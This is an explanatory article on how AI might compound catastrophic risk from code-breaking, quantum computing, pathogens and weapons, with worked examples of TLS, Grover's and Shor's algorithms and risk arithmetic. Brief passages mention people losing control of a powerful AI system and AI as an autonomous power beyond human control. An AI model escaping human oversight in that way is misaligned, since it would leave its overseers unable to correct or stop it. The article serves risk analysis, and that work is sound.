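# How AI combined with quantum computing, code-breaking and other technologies could lead to catastrophe

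## The basics of encryption, quantum computing and existential risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm by itself, and it could also make other powerful technologies more dangerous. Some writers on existential risk expect the worst outcomes to come from combining AI with technologies such as quantum computing, code-breaking, hacking, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Encryption drew new attention in late 2026, when AI companies announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of it. CBS News, in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, quoted the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, as saying that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography.

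### Existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would count, even if it killed nobody. A global catastrophe is harm on a world scale, such as many millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed tens of millions of people, but the societies it struck recovered.

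Congress wrote a narrower definition of existential risk into American law in 2022. In govinfo's copy of *Title 6—Domestic Security*, existential risk covers only human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The review article *Extinction of the human species* also limits existential risk to extinction, and acknowledges that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition. A probability estimate that uses the American definition therefore leaves out a permanent dictatorship, which the wider definition includes.

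A global catastrophe can lead to extinction, but not every one would. Broken encryption is neither a global catastrophe nor an extinction event by itself. It lets people read, steal and forge data, but it would cause global harm only if it led to something further, such as false commands to a power grid.

### One web connection from start to finish

When a customer opens a bank's website, her browser and the bank's server may never have exchanged a message before, and everything they send passes through equipment that belongs to strangers. They protect the connection with a procedure called Transport Layer Security. According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, it should ensure, even against an attacker who controls the whole network, that the server is who it claims to be, that only the two ends can read the data, and that nobody can alter the data unnoticed.

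Two machines that communicate securely start by agreeing on a key. They encrypt most of their traffic with symmetric encryption, in which one secret key both scrambles and unscrambles a message. The most common symmetric method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES is fast, but both machines need the same key, and they cannot send it unencrypted.

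Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. RSA and elliptic-curve systems are common kinds. Web connections have mostly relied on a related method, the Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two strangers establish a shared secret even if someone is listening to their messages.

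In a simplified version, both sides publicly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. After each calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by 17.

- The browser picks a secret number, 6. It computes 3^6 = 729, which leaves a remainder of 15, and sends the 15.
- The server picks its own secret, 7. It computes 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves 11, and sends the 11.
- The browser raises 11 to the power 6 and the server raises 15 to the power 7. Both are left with 8, which neither of them sent.

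The eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11. To get the 8, she must find one of the secret exponents. With numbers this small, she can try every possible exponent in a minute. Real connections use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve, and no published method lets an ordinary computer find the exponent in a useful amount of time.

In the real protocol, the browser sends its share (15 in the example) in its first message, along with a fresh random number and a list of the encryption methods it supports. The server replies with its own share and its choice of method. After that, the two machines encrypt everything they send each other.

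The browser now shares a key with whoever answered, which could be an impostor rather than the bank. So the server next sends a certificate, in which an organisation that the browser's maker trusts vouches that a particular public key belongs to the bank. The server then sends a digital signature, a mathematical proof that a message or software update comes from the holder of a secret key. The server computes the signature with its secret key, and the browser checks it with the public key in the certificate. The signature covers the entire exchange up to then, including the random numbers, so an impostor cannot reuse a signature copied from an earlier connection. A final check value, which each side computes from the shared keys, ties the bank's identity to this connection.

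The browser sends the customer's password only after this step. It splits the data into records and encrypts each one with a symmetric cipher, in a mode that also reveals any tampering. The public-key part of the connection is over within a fraction of a second, but the rest of the session depends on it.

### Secrecy and authenticity

An attacker who learns to solve the eavesdropper's problem can compute the shared secret from the two shares sent over the network and read the session. This also works on a recording, so intelligence agencies can store encrypted traffic now and read it once they can break the encryption, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

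Version 1.3 of the protocol offers a partial defence because both sides generate new shares for every connection. A thief who steals the bank's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt earlier recordings. This does not stop someone who can solve the underlying mathematical problem, because the recordings include the shares.

An attacker who can forge digital signatures, but not decrypt messages, gains nothing from old recordings. He has to act in the present, by posing as a bank to a customer who is connecting at that moment or by sending out a software update that devices will accept as genuine. Forgery lets him impersonate others and issue commands in their name. If he gets hostile code into a hospital's equipment, the hospital can remove it, whereas it cannot make exposed patient records private again. But someone may be hurt before the code is removed.

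The difference has shaped advice on what to replace first. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told organisations to replace key agreement before signatures, because stored traffic is already at risk, while forged signatures mainly help an attacker who is active on the connection. That reasoning suits websites, which can change a certificate quickly, but applies poorly to long-lived equipment. MeriTalk reported in *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* that the NSA told owners of national security systems in December 2026 to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys with which a device checks its own software. These may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

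### Believed hard, not proved hard

Nobody has proved that the eavesdropper's problem is hard. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve systems on the difficulty of reversing a calculation like the one above. The evidence for their security is that mathematicians have attacked both problems for decades without publishing a fast method for ordinary computers. Nobody expects a proof that no such method exists soon, because it would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

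An assumption of this kind can fail because someone builds a new kind of machine. For example, a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, would break RSA and elliptic-curve systems. The assumption can also fail because someone finds a new method of attack, which may run on ordinary computers.

SIKE, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers, had survived several rounds of an international competition. In 2022 two mathematicians, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, found a flaw in its original design that let them recover its secret keys in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Westerbaan (2024), in *The state of the post-quantum Internet*, called the attack "catastrophic".

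On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described something similar in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each company had found flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws lie "in the underlying mathematics", they wrote, so they are as old as the methods themselves, and they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods, so outside cryptographers cannot yet judge how serious the findings are. The companies also gave the standard argument for such testing, that a system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. How much trust is justified depends on the quality of those attempts, which until recently were all made by people.

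### Qubits, errors and logical qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical object, such as a single charged atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, whose state is a blend of 0 and 1. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the blend. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the chance of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel each other out. A group of qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so 128 qubits have 2^128 amplitudes, as many as there are 128-bit AES keys.

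A quantum computer can put all 2^128 keys into one blended state and run a test on the whole blend, which is why popular accounts often conclude that it tries every answer at once. But a measurement then returns one key at random, and the chance that it is the right one is 1 in 2^128, no better than a blind guess. To do better, the programmer has to arrange the cancellations so that wrong answers become less likely and the right one more likely. People know how to do this well only for certain problems. The gain is enormous for factoring but much smaller for plain searching.

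Qubits are also fragile. Stray heat, radiation and slightly inaccurate control disturb their amplitudes often enough to ruin a calculation with millions of steps. Engineers deal with this by spreading the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many error-prone "physical" ones and repeatedly checking the group for signs of error without reading the information itself.

Protecting qubits from errors takes time as well as hardware. Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, says a physical operation on superconducting qubits takes about 100 nanoseconds, while one important type of logical operation takes between one microsecond and tens of microseconds. He cites Samuel Jaques, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, who says each logical operation of this type requires about 2^16 (some 65,000) physical ones. A reader can therefore learn little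 from an announcement of a thousand-qubit machine without knowing whether its makers counted physical or logical qubits.

### Grover's algorithm and symmetric keys

The best-known quantum attack on symmetric encryption is Grover's algorithm, a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. An ordinary search for the correct key among N possibilities takes up to N trials, while Grover's algorithm takes about π/4 × √N.

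The smallest useful case has four keys. Each starts with an amplitude of 1/2, which gives it a one-in-four chance of being measured. The algorithm runs the test, which flips the sign of the right key's amplitude to −1/2 and brings the average of the four amplitudes to 1/4. It then reflects every amplitude about that average, which takes the three wrong keys from 1/2 to 0 and the right key from −1/2 to 1. A measurement now gives the right key with certainty, after a single test. A second round would bring the chance back down to one in four. With more keys, each round adds only a little to the right key's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of keys, whereas a machine that really tried every key at once would need one round however many there were.

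For a 128-bit key, Grover's algorithm cuts about 2^128 trials to about 2^64 steps. That sounds alarming because ordinary computers can search 2^64 keys. In Valsorda's example, a single processor would take about 3,000 years to do this at five nanoseconds per key, but dividing the keys among 65,536 processors reduces the time to 16 days.

The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, because each works on the state that the previous one left behind. At one microsecond a step, 2^64 steps take more than half a million years. An attacker could split the keys among 65,536 quantum computers, but each would still have to run 2^56 steps. The search would finish only 256 times sooner, and the total work would rise from 2^64 steps to 2^72. Valsorda calculates that finishing within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits of 724 logical qubits each, even on assumptions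 that favour the attacker.

Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit symmetric keys adds a margin of safety against quantum computers but isn't necessary. Valsorda quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal standards for cryptography, as expecting 128-bit AES to remain secure "for decades to come", on the condition that nobody finds a new weakness in AES itself. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security also still recommends 128-bit AES for new systems. The common advice that everyone should move to 256 bits rests on a rule of thumb that quantum computers halve the strength of a symmetric key. By that rule, breaking a 256-bit key would still take 2^128 steps in a row, so 256-bit keys are safe even on the most pessimistic reading.

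The quantum threat to the bank's customer is therefore in the handshake that opens her connection, when the machines agree on a key and check a signature. A strong symmetric cipher won't protect her if the attacker can compute its key from a recording of the handshake.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods designed to withstand both quantum and conventional attacks. These methods run on ordinary computers, unlike quantum cryptography, which uses special equipment to send keys as particles of light. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

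The new methods do the same jobs in the web connection. With ML-KEM, the browser sends a fresh public key in its first message, the server uses that key to encrypt a random secret, and the browser decrypts the reply. Most users probably did not notice the change because it came with routine updates. *Let's stay encrypted* (Westerbaan, 2026) lists Apple's iOS 26 and macOS 26 among the systems that turned on ML-KEM by default.

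Adoption of post-quantum encryption has been quick. In early 2024 Westerbaan found that nearly two per cent of TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare were post-quantum. By December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI*, Cloudflare put the share at 73 per cent of human traffic on its network. That figure overstates adoption across the web, since the company has switched the feature on for nearly all the sites it serves. A scan that Westerbaan cites found that 41 per cent of the million most popular websites supported post-quantum encryption in February 2026, up from 28 per cent eleven months earlier.

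These figures all concern key agreement. For signatures, Cloudflare reported only early pilots of its own in 2026, and warned that the larger post-quantum signatures may slow some connections. If a customer's browser and bank both have the update, their connection can therefore have post-quantum secrecy while the bank still proves its identity with an older signature.

Post-quantum methods also rest on unproved assumptions, as SIKE's failure showed. Many websites therefore use a hybrid, which mixes a secret from an elliptic-curve exchange with one from ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. After Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on the family of lattice problems behind both standards, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel that assesses new attacks, encouraged hybrids built on different mathematical foundations in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's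 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group advised organisations to keep replacing their older systems, which would take far fewer quantum resources to break than the new attack needs.

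## The argument that AI multiplies the danger of other technologies

Building a nuclear weapon or releasing an engineered disease is hard for much the same reason as breaking a hybrid connection. It requires succeeding at several difficult tasks, and failure at any one usually ends the project. Some writers on existential risk fear that AI could help with many of those tasks at once, across several dangerous technologies.

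A common name for this idea is "AI convergence". In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence*, the campaign group applies the term to AI amplifying the risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies, which policymakers have usually studied one at a time. The argument has four premises:

1. Some technologies can cause a global catastrophe, or soon will.
2. They have not done so partly because they are difficult to build and use, and partly because people have defences against them.
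3. Advanced AI will reduce the difficulty or weaken the defences.
4. Defenders will not gain enough from AI to make up for this.

Few people dispute that nuclear arsenals could cause a global catastrophe. People disagree about how much easier AI will make it to cause one, and about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

### When two risks compound

Two technologies compound each other's risk when together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Measuring this requires four probabilities of catastrophe over the same period: with neither technology, with AI only, with the other technology only, and with both.

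compounding = (both − neither) − (AI only − neither) − (other only − neither)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe over a decade is 1 per cent with neither technology, 2 per cent with only AI and 3 per cent with only the other technology. AI adds one percentage point and the other technology adds two, so the risk with both would be 4 per cent if their effects simply added up. If it is actually 9 per cent, the extra five points come from compounding. If it is 4 per cent, there is no compounding, however dangerous each technology is on its own.

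Two independent risks of 10 per cent give a 19 per cent chance that at least one occurs. This is one percentage point less than their sum, because both sometimes occur. A long list of dangerous technologies is therefore not evidence that they make each other more dangerous.

Nobody can observe the four probabilities directly. The philosopher Toby Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about Ord's book *The Precipice*, that estimates of existential risk have to rest on the best available evidence and a good deal of reasoning about things that have never happened, because they cannot come from repeated trials. The definition is still useful because it requires anyone who claims that two technologies compound to explain what the pair can do that neither could do alone.

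*Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, uses a formula common in national security work, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat means the people who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that follows. The Federation thinks AI may raise all three by giving attackers new abilities, making important systems more complex and opaque, and leaving less time to respond when something fails. Because the factors multiply, raising each by half would make the risk about 3.4 times as large, compared with 2.5 times if the three increases were added.

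The formula is better for organising a discussion than for forecasting. The report's summary doesn't quantify the three factors and says only that AI "may" raise them. It also acknowledges that the factors could overlap. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, a weakness in their oversight would itself have produced a new threat.

AI could make another technology more dangerous in at least five ways:

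- It could remove a bottleneck, a step that a harmful project cannot skip and that limits its chance of success.
- It could speed up invention, so that dangerous technologies arrive sooner and closer together.
- It could widen access, so that more people are able to make an attempt.
- It could disable a defence that used to contain the danger.
- It could make failures happen together when people had counted on them happening separately.

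Each of these needs its own evidence. For example, a study showing that AI helps experienced virologists work faster would not show that it lets a beginner do the same work.

### A project with five steps

A person attempting a harmful project with five necessary steps might have a 10 per cent chance of success at each. If success at one step does not affect the others, the chance of completing the project is 0.1 to the power of five, or one in 100,000.

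If AI raises the chance of success at every step to 30 per cent, the project succeeds about once in 412 attempts. That is 243 times as often, even though the chance at each step only tripled, because the improvements multiply.

The result is very different if AI cannot help with one of the steps. If that step has a 1 per cent chance of success, the whole project has only a 1 per cent chance, even if AI makes the other four steps certain. Forecasters therefore have to identify the hardest remaining step and ask whether AI affects it.

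A second technology can matter a great deal. In a version of the earlier example, AI raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent for four of the project's five steps but does not help with the last, which is laboratory work. Automated laboratory equipment raises the chance to 50 per cent for only that step.

| Help available | Successes per 100,000 attempts | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
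| AI only | 625 | 624 |
| Automated equipment only | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 3,125 | 3,124 |

The equipment adds 2,500 successes in a world with AI but only four in a world without it, where it looks almost harmless. Together, the two technologies add 3,124 successes. AI alone would add 624 and the equipment alone would add four, so the remaining 2,496, about four-fifths of the total increase, come from combining them. Regulators who assessed the two technologies separately would miss most of the danger.

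Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI removes earlier bottlenecks, so one motivated person could do what used to take teams of experts and significant resources. But a team supplies practical skill, equipment and materials as well as knowledge. Even an AI system that explained bomb design perfectly would not supply the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that an atomic bomb needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) recommends studying an AI model together with the people, procedures and equipment around it, because the outcome depends on what people do with the model's answers.

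The arithmetic also assumes one try at each step, but people can try again. A step with a 10 per cent chance of success has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. AI makes repeated tries very cheap when the work is done on a computer. According to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*, staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimate that a network of AI agents could try tens of thousands of variations of an algorithm for a few hundred dollars. Trying again is much harder when each failure uses up scarce material or may attract the police. The steps are not independent either, because a group that is good at one is probably good at others. This makes success more likely than multiplying average chances would suggest.

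### Faster invention

AI could also add to the danger by helping people invent new technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

One thought experiment illustrates the pace by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into one decade. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Decisions would get worse in the compressed decade because people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, and institutions would keep their schedules. If those sped up equally, the same events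 would just happen sooner.

Their estimate comes from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only 68 per cent. Dividing by A^2.4 allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. Making progress ten times as fast straight away requires about 21.5 times as much research effort. Keeping up that pace for ten years then requires effort to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of the usual 4 per cent, which multiplies it by another 29, to about 620 times its starting level.

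In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it has caught up with human researchers. That is roughly a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, far more than the equation requires.

The argument is weakest in assuming that thinking can replace everything else research needs, such as time for drug trials and equipment for laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable equation, in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments to finish. The ten-million-fold increase then produces growth of 19.6 per cent a year, against the 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that on this version the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also become harder to find. They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, partly because average progress can be very fast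 even if some fields make no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advance quickly enough.

That reply may hold for technology as a whole, but it does not show that any particular weapon will arrive early. Rapid progress in mathematics will not produce a weapon that depends on years of experiments. Code-breaking on ordinary computers is mostly mathematics, so AI might speed it up long before it does much for quantum hardware or new pathogens, which people have to build or grow and then test.

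The two authors worry about weapons including engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of insect-sized drones. They calculate that one armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. The drones are a good example of compounding because the software could not hurt anyone without the hardware, which would be far less dangerous without software to steer it. But the calculation concerns only volume and does not show that anyone could manufacture, power and direct ten billion drones.

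### Wider access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

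Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Secrecy fails because other physicists soon make the same discovery, and a ban fails because the materials are everywhere. Most people would never use such a bomb, but some among billions would, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, and they would destroy many cities. Real nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since the physicists who discovered fission could not have known beforehand how difficult a bomb would be to make.

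His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire "a set of capabilities" that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no dependable way to solve global problems that touch on national security, and people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

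The more damage a weapon can do in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who could build one bulky nuclear device after a year's work. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because one success by one group would be enough. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

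Wider access also weakens the protection a bottleneck provides. In the five-step project, a step with a 1 per cent chance of success limits each attempt to at most a 1 per cent chance, but more people can try. If 100 groups each make one attempt with a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. At the original odds of one in 100,000, it would be 0.1 per cent.

Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology in general, and his phrase "a set of capabilities" allows for a technology that becomes a black ball only after another one arrives. AI could turn an existing technology into a black ball by making it easy to use, even if nobody invents a new weapon. The AI would not need to be superhuman. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three common views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but manageable "normal technology", and that it may become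 an autonomous power beyond human control. Even if the "normal technology" view is right, AI could spread dangerous abilities to more people.

The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound. By "devastation" Bostrom means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, now more than a billion people, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Both are global catastrophes but not existential ones, though he also defines a stricter version that covers existential catastrophe. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says nobody should be confident that it is false. The story of the easy bomb shows that a black ball is conceivable, but not how likely one is. The remedies he examines, far more intensive policing and stronger global government, could themselves help bring about a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

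### Lost defences and simultaneous failures

Some of the most dangerous combinations might involve no new weapons or users. Bostrom cites missile submarines, which discourage a nuclear first strike because an attacker cannot expect to destroy them all. If a new technology made them easy to track, each side would have a reason to fire first, before it lost its own weapons. Breaking encryption would also remove a defence without adding a weapon.

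*Compound existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, illustrates the pattern with the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the diverted planes crowded Tenerife's. Aircraft normally taxied and took off on separate routes, but the congestion made that impossible. A safety study of the Tenerife runway alone would probably have missed the danger.

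Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one by itself. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls the opposite, something that makes a catastrophe less likely, a security factor. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He told Fitch that ruling out such a war for the coming century might remove a tenth of all existential risk. He also thinks climate change matters more as a source of conflict and distraction than as a direct threat to human survival. He suggested that AI could be a risk factor too, if it put so many people out of work that desperate governments turned to extreme policies.

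The tenth is Ord's personal judgement, not a calculation. Such shares need not add up to 100 per cent. If a catastrophe requires both a war and an engineered disease, it counts towards both shares, because preventing either one would prevent it. Calling AI a risk factor therefore does not show that it compounds with any particular technology.

Separate systems can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose a hospital has three backup systems, each down one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three are down together one day in a million. If all three run on the same AI software and its faults cause most of the failures, the figure could be close to one day in a hundred. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) connects this kind of danger with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents",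 in which small faults interact in a complex, tightly connected system and bring it down even though each part seems to work as intended.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) extends the idea to whole societies. It describes many smaller disruptions gradually weakening markets, democratic institutions and public trust, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next and could end in irreversible collapse. How such failures could spread is clearer than why they would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars and pandemics that damaged many systems at once, so the argument also needs a reason why they would not recover this time.

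### Missing mechanisms, doubtful steps and better defences

Writers often claim that AI could combine dangerously with other technologies without explaining how. The Marconi Society's *Emerging AI and Convergence Risks* warns that AI, quantum computing and robotics together could create new "eigen-dynamics" and make it impossible to switch systems off. The Society, which promotes communications technology, describes quantum computing as a "massive computational amplifier" but names no calculation that a quantum computer would perform for the AI. Quantum computers offer large gains only on certain problems, so the claim has very little content without such an example. Chin similarly complains that most writing on catastrophic AI risk is vague and lacks a step-by-step account of how today's systems could lead to disaster.

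The remedy is to write down each step, as Chin does in tracing how a hazard, such as an AI model with dangerous biological abilities, could lead to an event, such as the release of a pathogen, and then to deaths. Some claims about convergence hold up well when laid out this way. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says that AI systems could design thousands of new chemical weapons and that most of these compounds were not on any government watch-list. This would make design easier and also get round a defence, because a supplier who checks orders against a list would not recognise a compound missing from it. But someone still has to make the chemical and spread it, and the Institute does not show that difficulty designing chemicals was what held poisoners back.

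A sceptic can also use the five-step arithmetic against the argument. If a scenario depends on five claims, each with an even chance of being true, its probability is about 3 per cent. Adding vivid details makes a scenario more convincing even though each one lowers its probability.

Supporters of the argument can reply that there are many routes to catastrophe and only one has to succeed. Ten independent scenarios at about 3 per cent each give a total of about 27 per cent. But the scenarios are seldom independent. Many assume that AI will keep improving quickly, that its safeguards will fail and that defenders will be slow to respond. If the ten scenarios shared four of their five uncertain claims, the total would be only about 6 per cent. The sceptic is right about any single detailed story. The broader argument survives, but its strength depends heavily on a few shared assumptions, and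 adding more scenarios does little to support them.

The hardest objection to settle is that AI also helps defenders. A system that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them, and better technology can protect people from disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and monitoring for new pathogens. Bostrom accepts that some vulnerabilities could close once protection is good and cheap enough, though he suspects that no such protection may be possible against nuclear weapons.

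Defenders have the advantage of being able to concentrate on a single step of the five-step project. If AI has raised an attacker's chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent at every step, defenders can restore the original odds for the whole project by cutting the chance at just one step to 0.12 per cent. They might do this by controlling a material that every attacker needs. This works only if the attacker cannot bypass that step, and AI may be good at finding a way to do so.

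Timing may favour attackers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, partly because the law required 15 days' public notice. Such delays would do more harm if new threats appeared every few months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, even though some of the new technology would offer protection. The Federation of American Scientists recommends restricting and delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers, while strengthening the use of AI in defence. Delaying access helps only if defenders use the time to repair their systems, and only until someone else develops or steals the same abilities.

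## How a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption

Defenders need to replace RSA and elliptic-curve encryption before someone builds a quantum computer large enough to break them. The method of attack, Peter Shor's algorithm, has been public since 1994. Researchers have worked out in growing detail how large the machine would have to be, and their estimates have fallen from billions of physical qubits to tens of thousands under the most favourable assumptions. Nobody has yet built a machine that could run the attack on a real key.

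### Factoring by finding a period

An RSA public key contains a large number, N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key. Shor's algorithm finds them by first calculating how many steps a sequence of remainders takes to repeat.

The first step in factoring 15 is to choose a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 2. The next is to divide the powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders. The powers 2, 4, 8 and 16 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1. This sequence repeats every four steps, so its period is 4.

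Since 2^4 leaves a remainder of 1, 15 must divide 2^4 − 1 exactly. The period is even, so this number splits into two brackets:

2^4 − 1 = (2^2 − 1) × (2^2 + 1) = 3 × 5

N always divides the product of the two brackets. If N divides neither bracket alone, each bracket is a multiple of one of N's two primes, and that prime is the greatest common divisor of the bracket and N. Here N is 15 and the brackets are 3 and 5, so the greatest common divisors are also 3 and 5.

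With larger numbers, the brackets are usually multiples of the primes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of 77. With 18 as the starting number, the period is 30. Dividing 18^15 by 77 leaves a remainder of 43, so the brackets are 42 and 44. Their greatest common divisors with 77 are 7 and 11.

Some starting numbers fail. When the powers of 14 are divided by 15, the remainders repeat with a period of 2, but the brackets are then 13 and 15, whose greatest common divisors with 15 are only 1 and 15. An odd period also fails, because the number does not split into two brackets. At least half of all starting numbers work, so a few attempts are normally enough.

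An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except for finding the period. In RSA-2048, a common version whose N is 2,048 bits long, the number of steps before the sequence repeats can be hundreds of digits long, which is too many for anyone to list.

### What the quantum computer does

For N = 15, four qubits can hold every exponent from 0 to 15 in one blended state. The machine computes the remainder of 2^x when divided by 15 for the whole blend and puts the results in a second group of qubits. If the operator measures the second group and gets 4, the first group is left with a blend of only the exponents that produce 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.

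These are four apart, so the period is four. But a measurement now would return just one of them at random, which would not reveal the spacing. The machine first has to apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform.

The transform depends on amplitudes having a direction as well as a size, like the hand of a clock. A negative amplitude points the opposite way to a positive one, and others point in between. For each possible result c, the transform rotates the amplitude of every exponent x by c × x ÷ 16 of a full circle, then adds the rotated amplitudes.

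- For c = 4, the four amplitudes turn through 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and 7/2 circles. They all end up pointing the same way, so they reinforce each other.
- For c = 1, they turn through 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of a circle. They end up evenly spaced around the clock, so they cancel out.

Only 0, 4, 8 and 12 remain possible, each with a one-in-four chance. Dividing them by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The denominator of 1/4 and 3/4 is the period, 4. The fraction 1/2 would give a period of 2, which the operator can reject because 2^2 leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 1. A result of 0 gives no information about the period. If she gets 0 or 1/2, she runs the machine again.

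With a realistic N, the surviving results are only close to the ideal fractions, and an ordinary computer has to find the fraction that fits. This works if the exponent register is long enough, which in Shor's original version means about twice as many bits as N. Later versions need far fewer qubits.

### The same attack on elliptic curves

Shor's method also solves the eavesdropper's problem in the Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the earlier example, the browser sent 15, the remainder of 3^6 divided by 17, and the eavesdropper needed to find the 6. She can use the calculation 3^a ÷ 15^b, in the same arithmetic of remainders. Because 15 stands for 3^6, this equals 3^(a − 6b). Raising a by 6 and b by 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so the calculation repeats in steps of (6, 1), where the 6 is the secret. A quantum computer finds this step using one register for a and another for b.

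Elliptic-curve systems replace powers with points on a curve. Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, consists of the solutions to y² = x³ + 7 when arithmetic is done with remainders after division by a 256-bit prime. A fixed rule "adds" any two points to give a third. The public key Q is the sum of d copies of a starting point G, where d is the secret key. The attacker calculates aG − bQ, which equals (a − db)G and therefore stays the same when a increases by d and b increases by 1.

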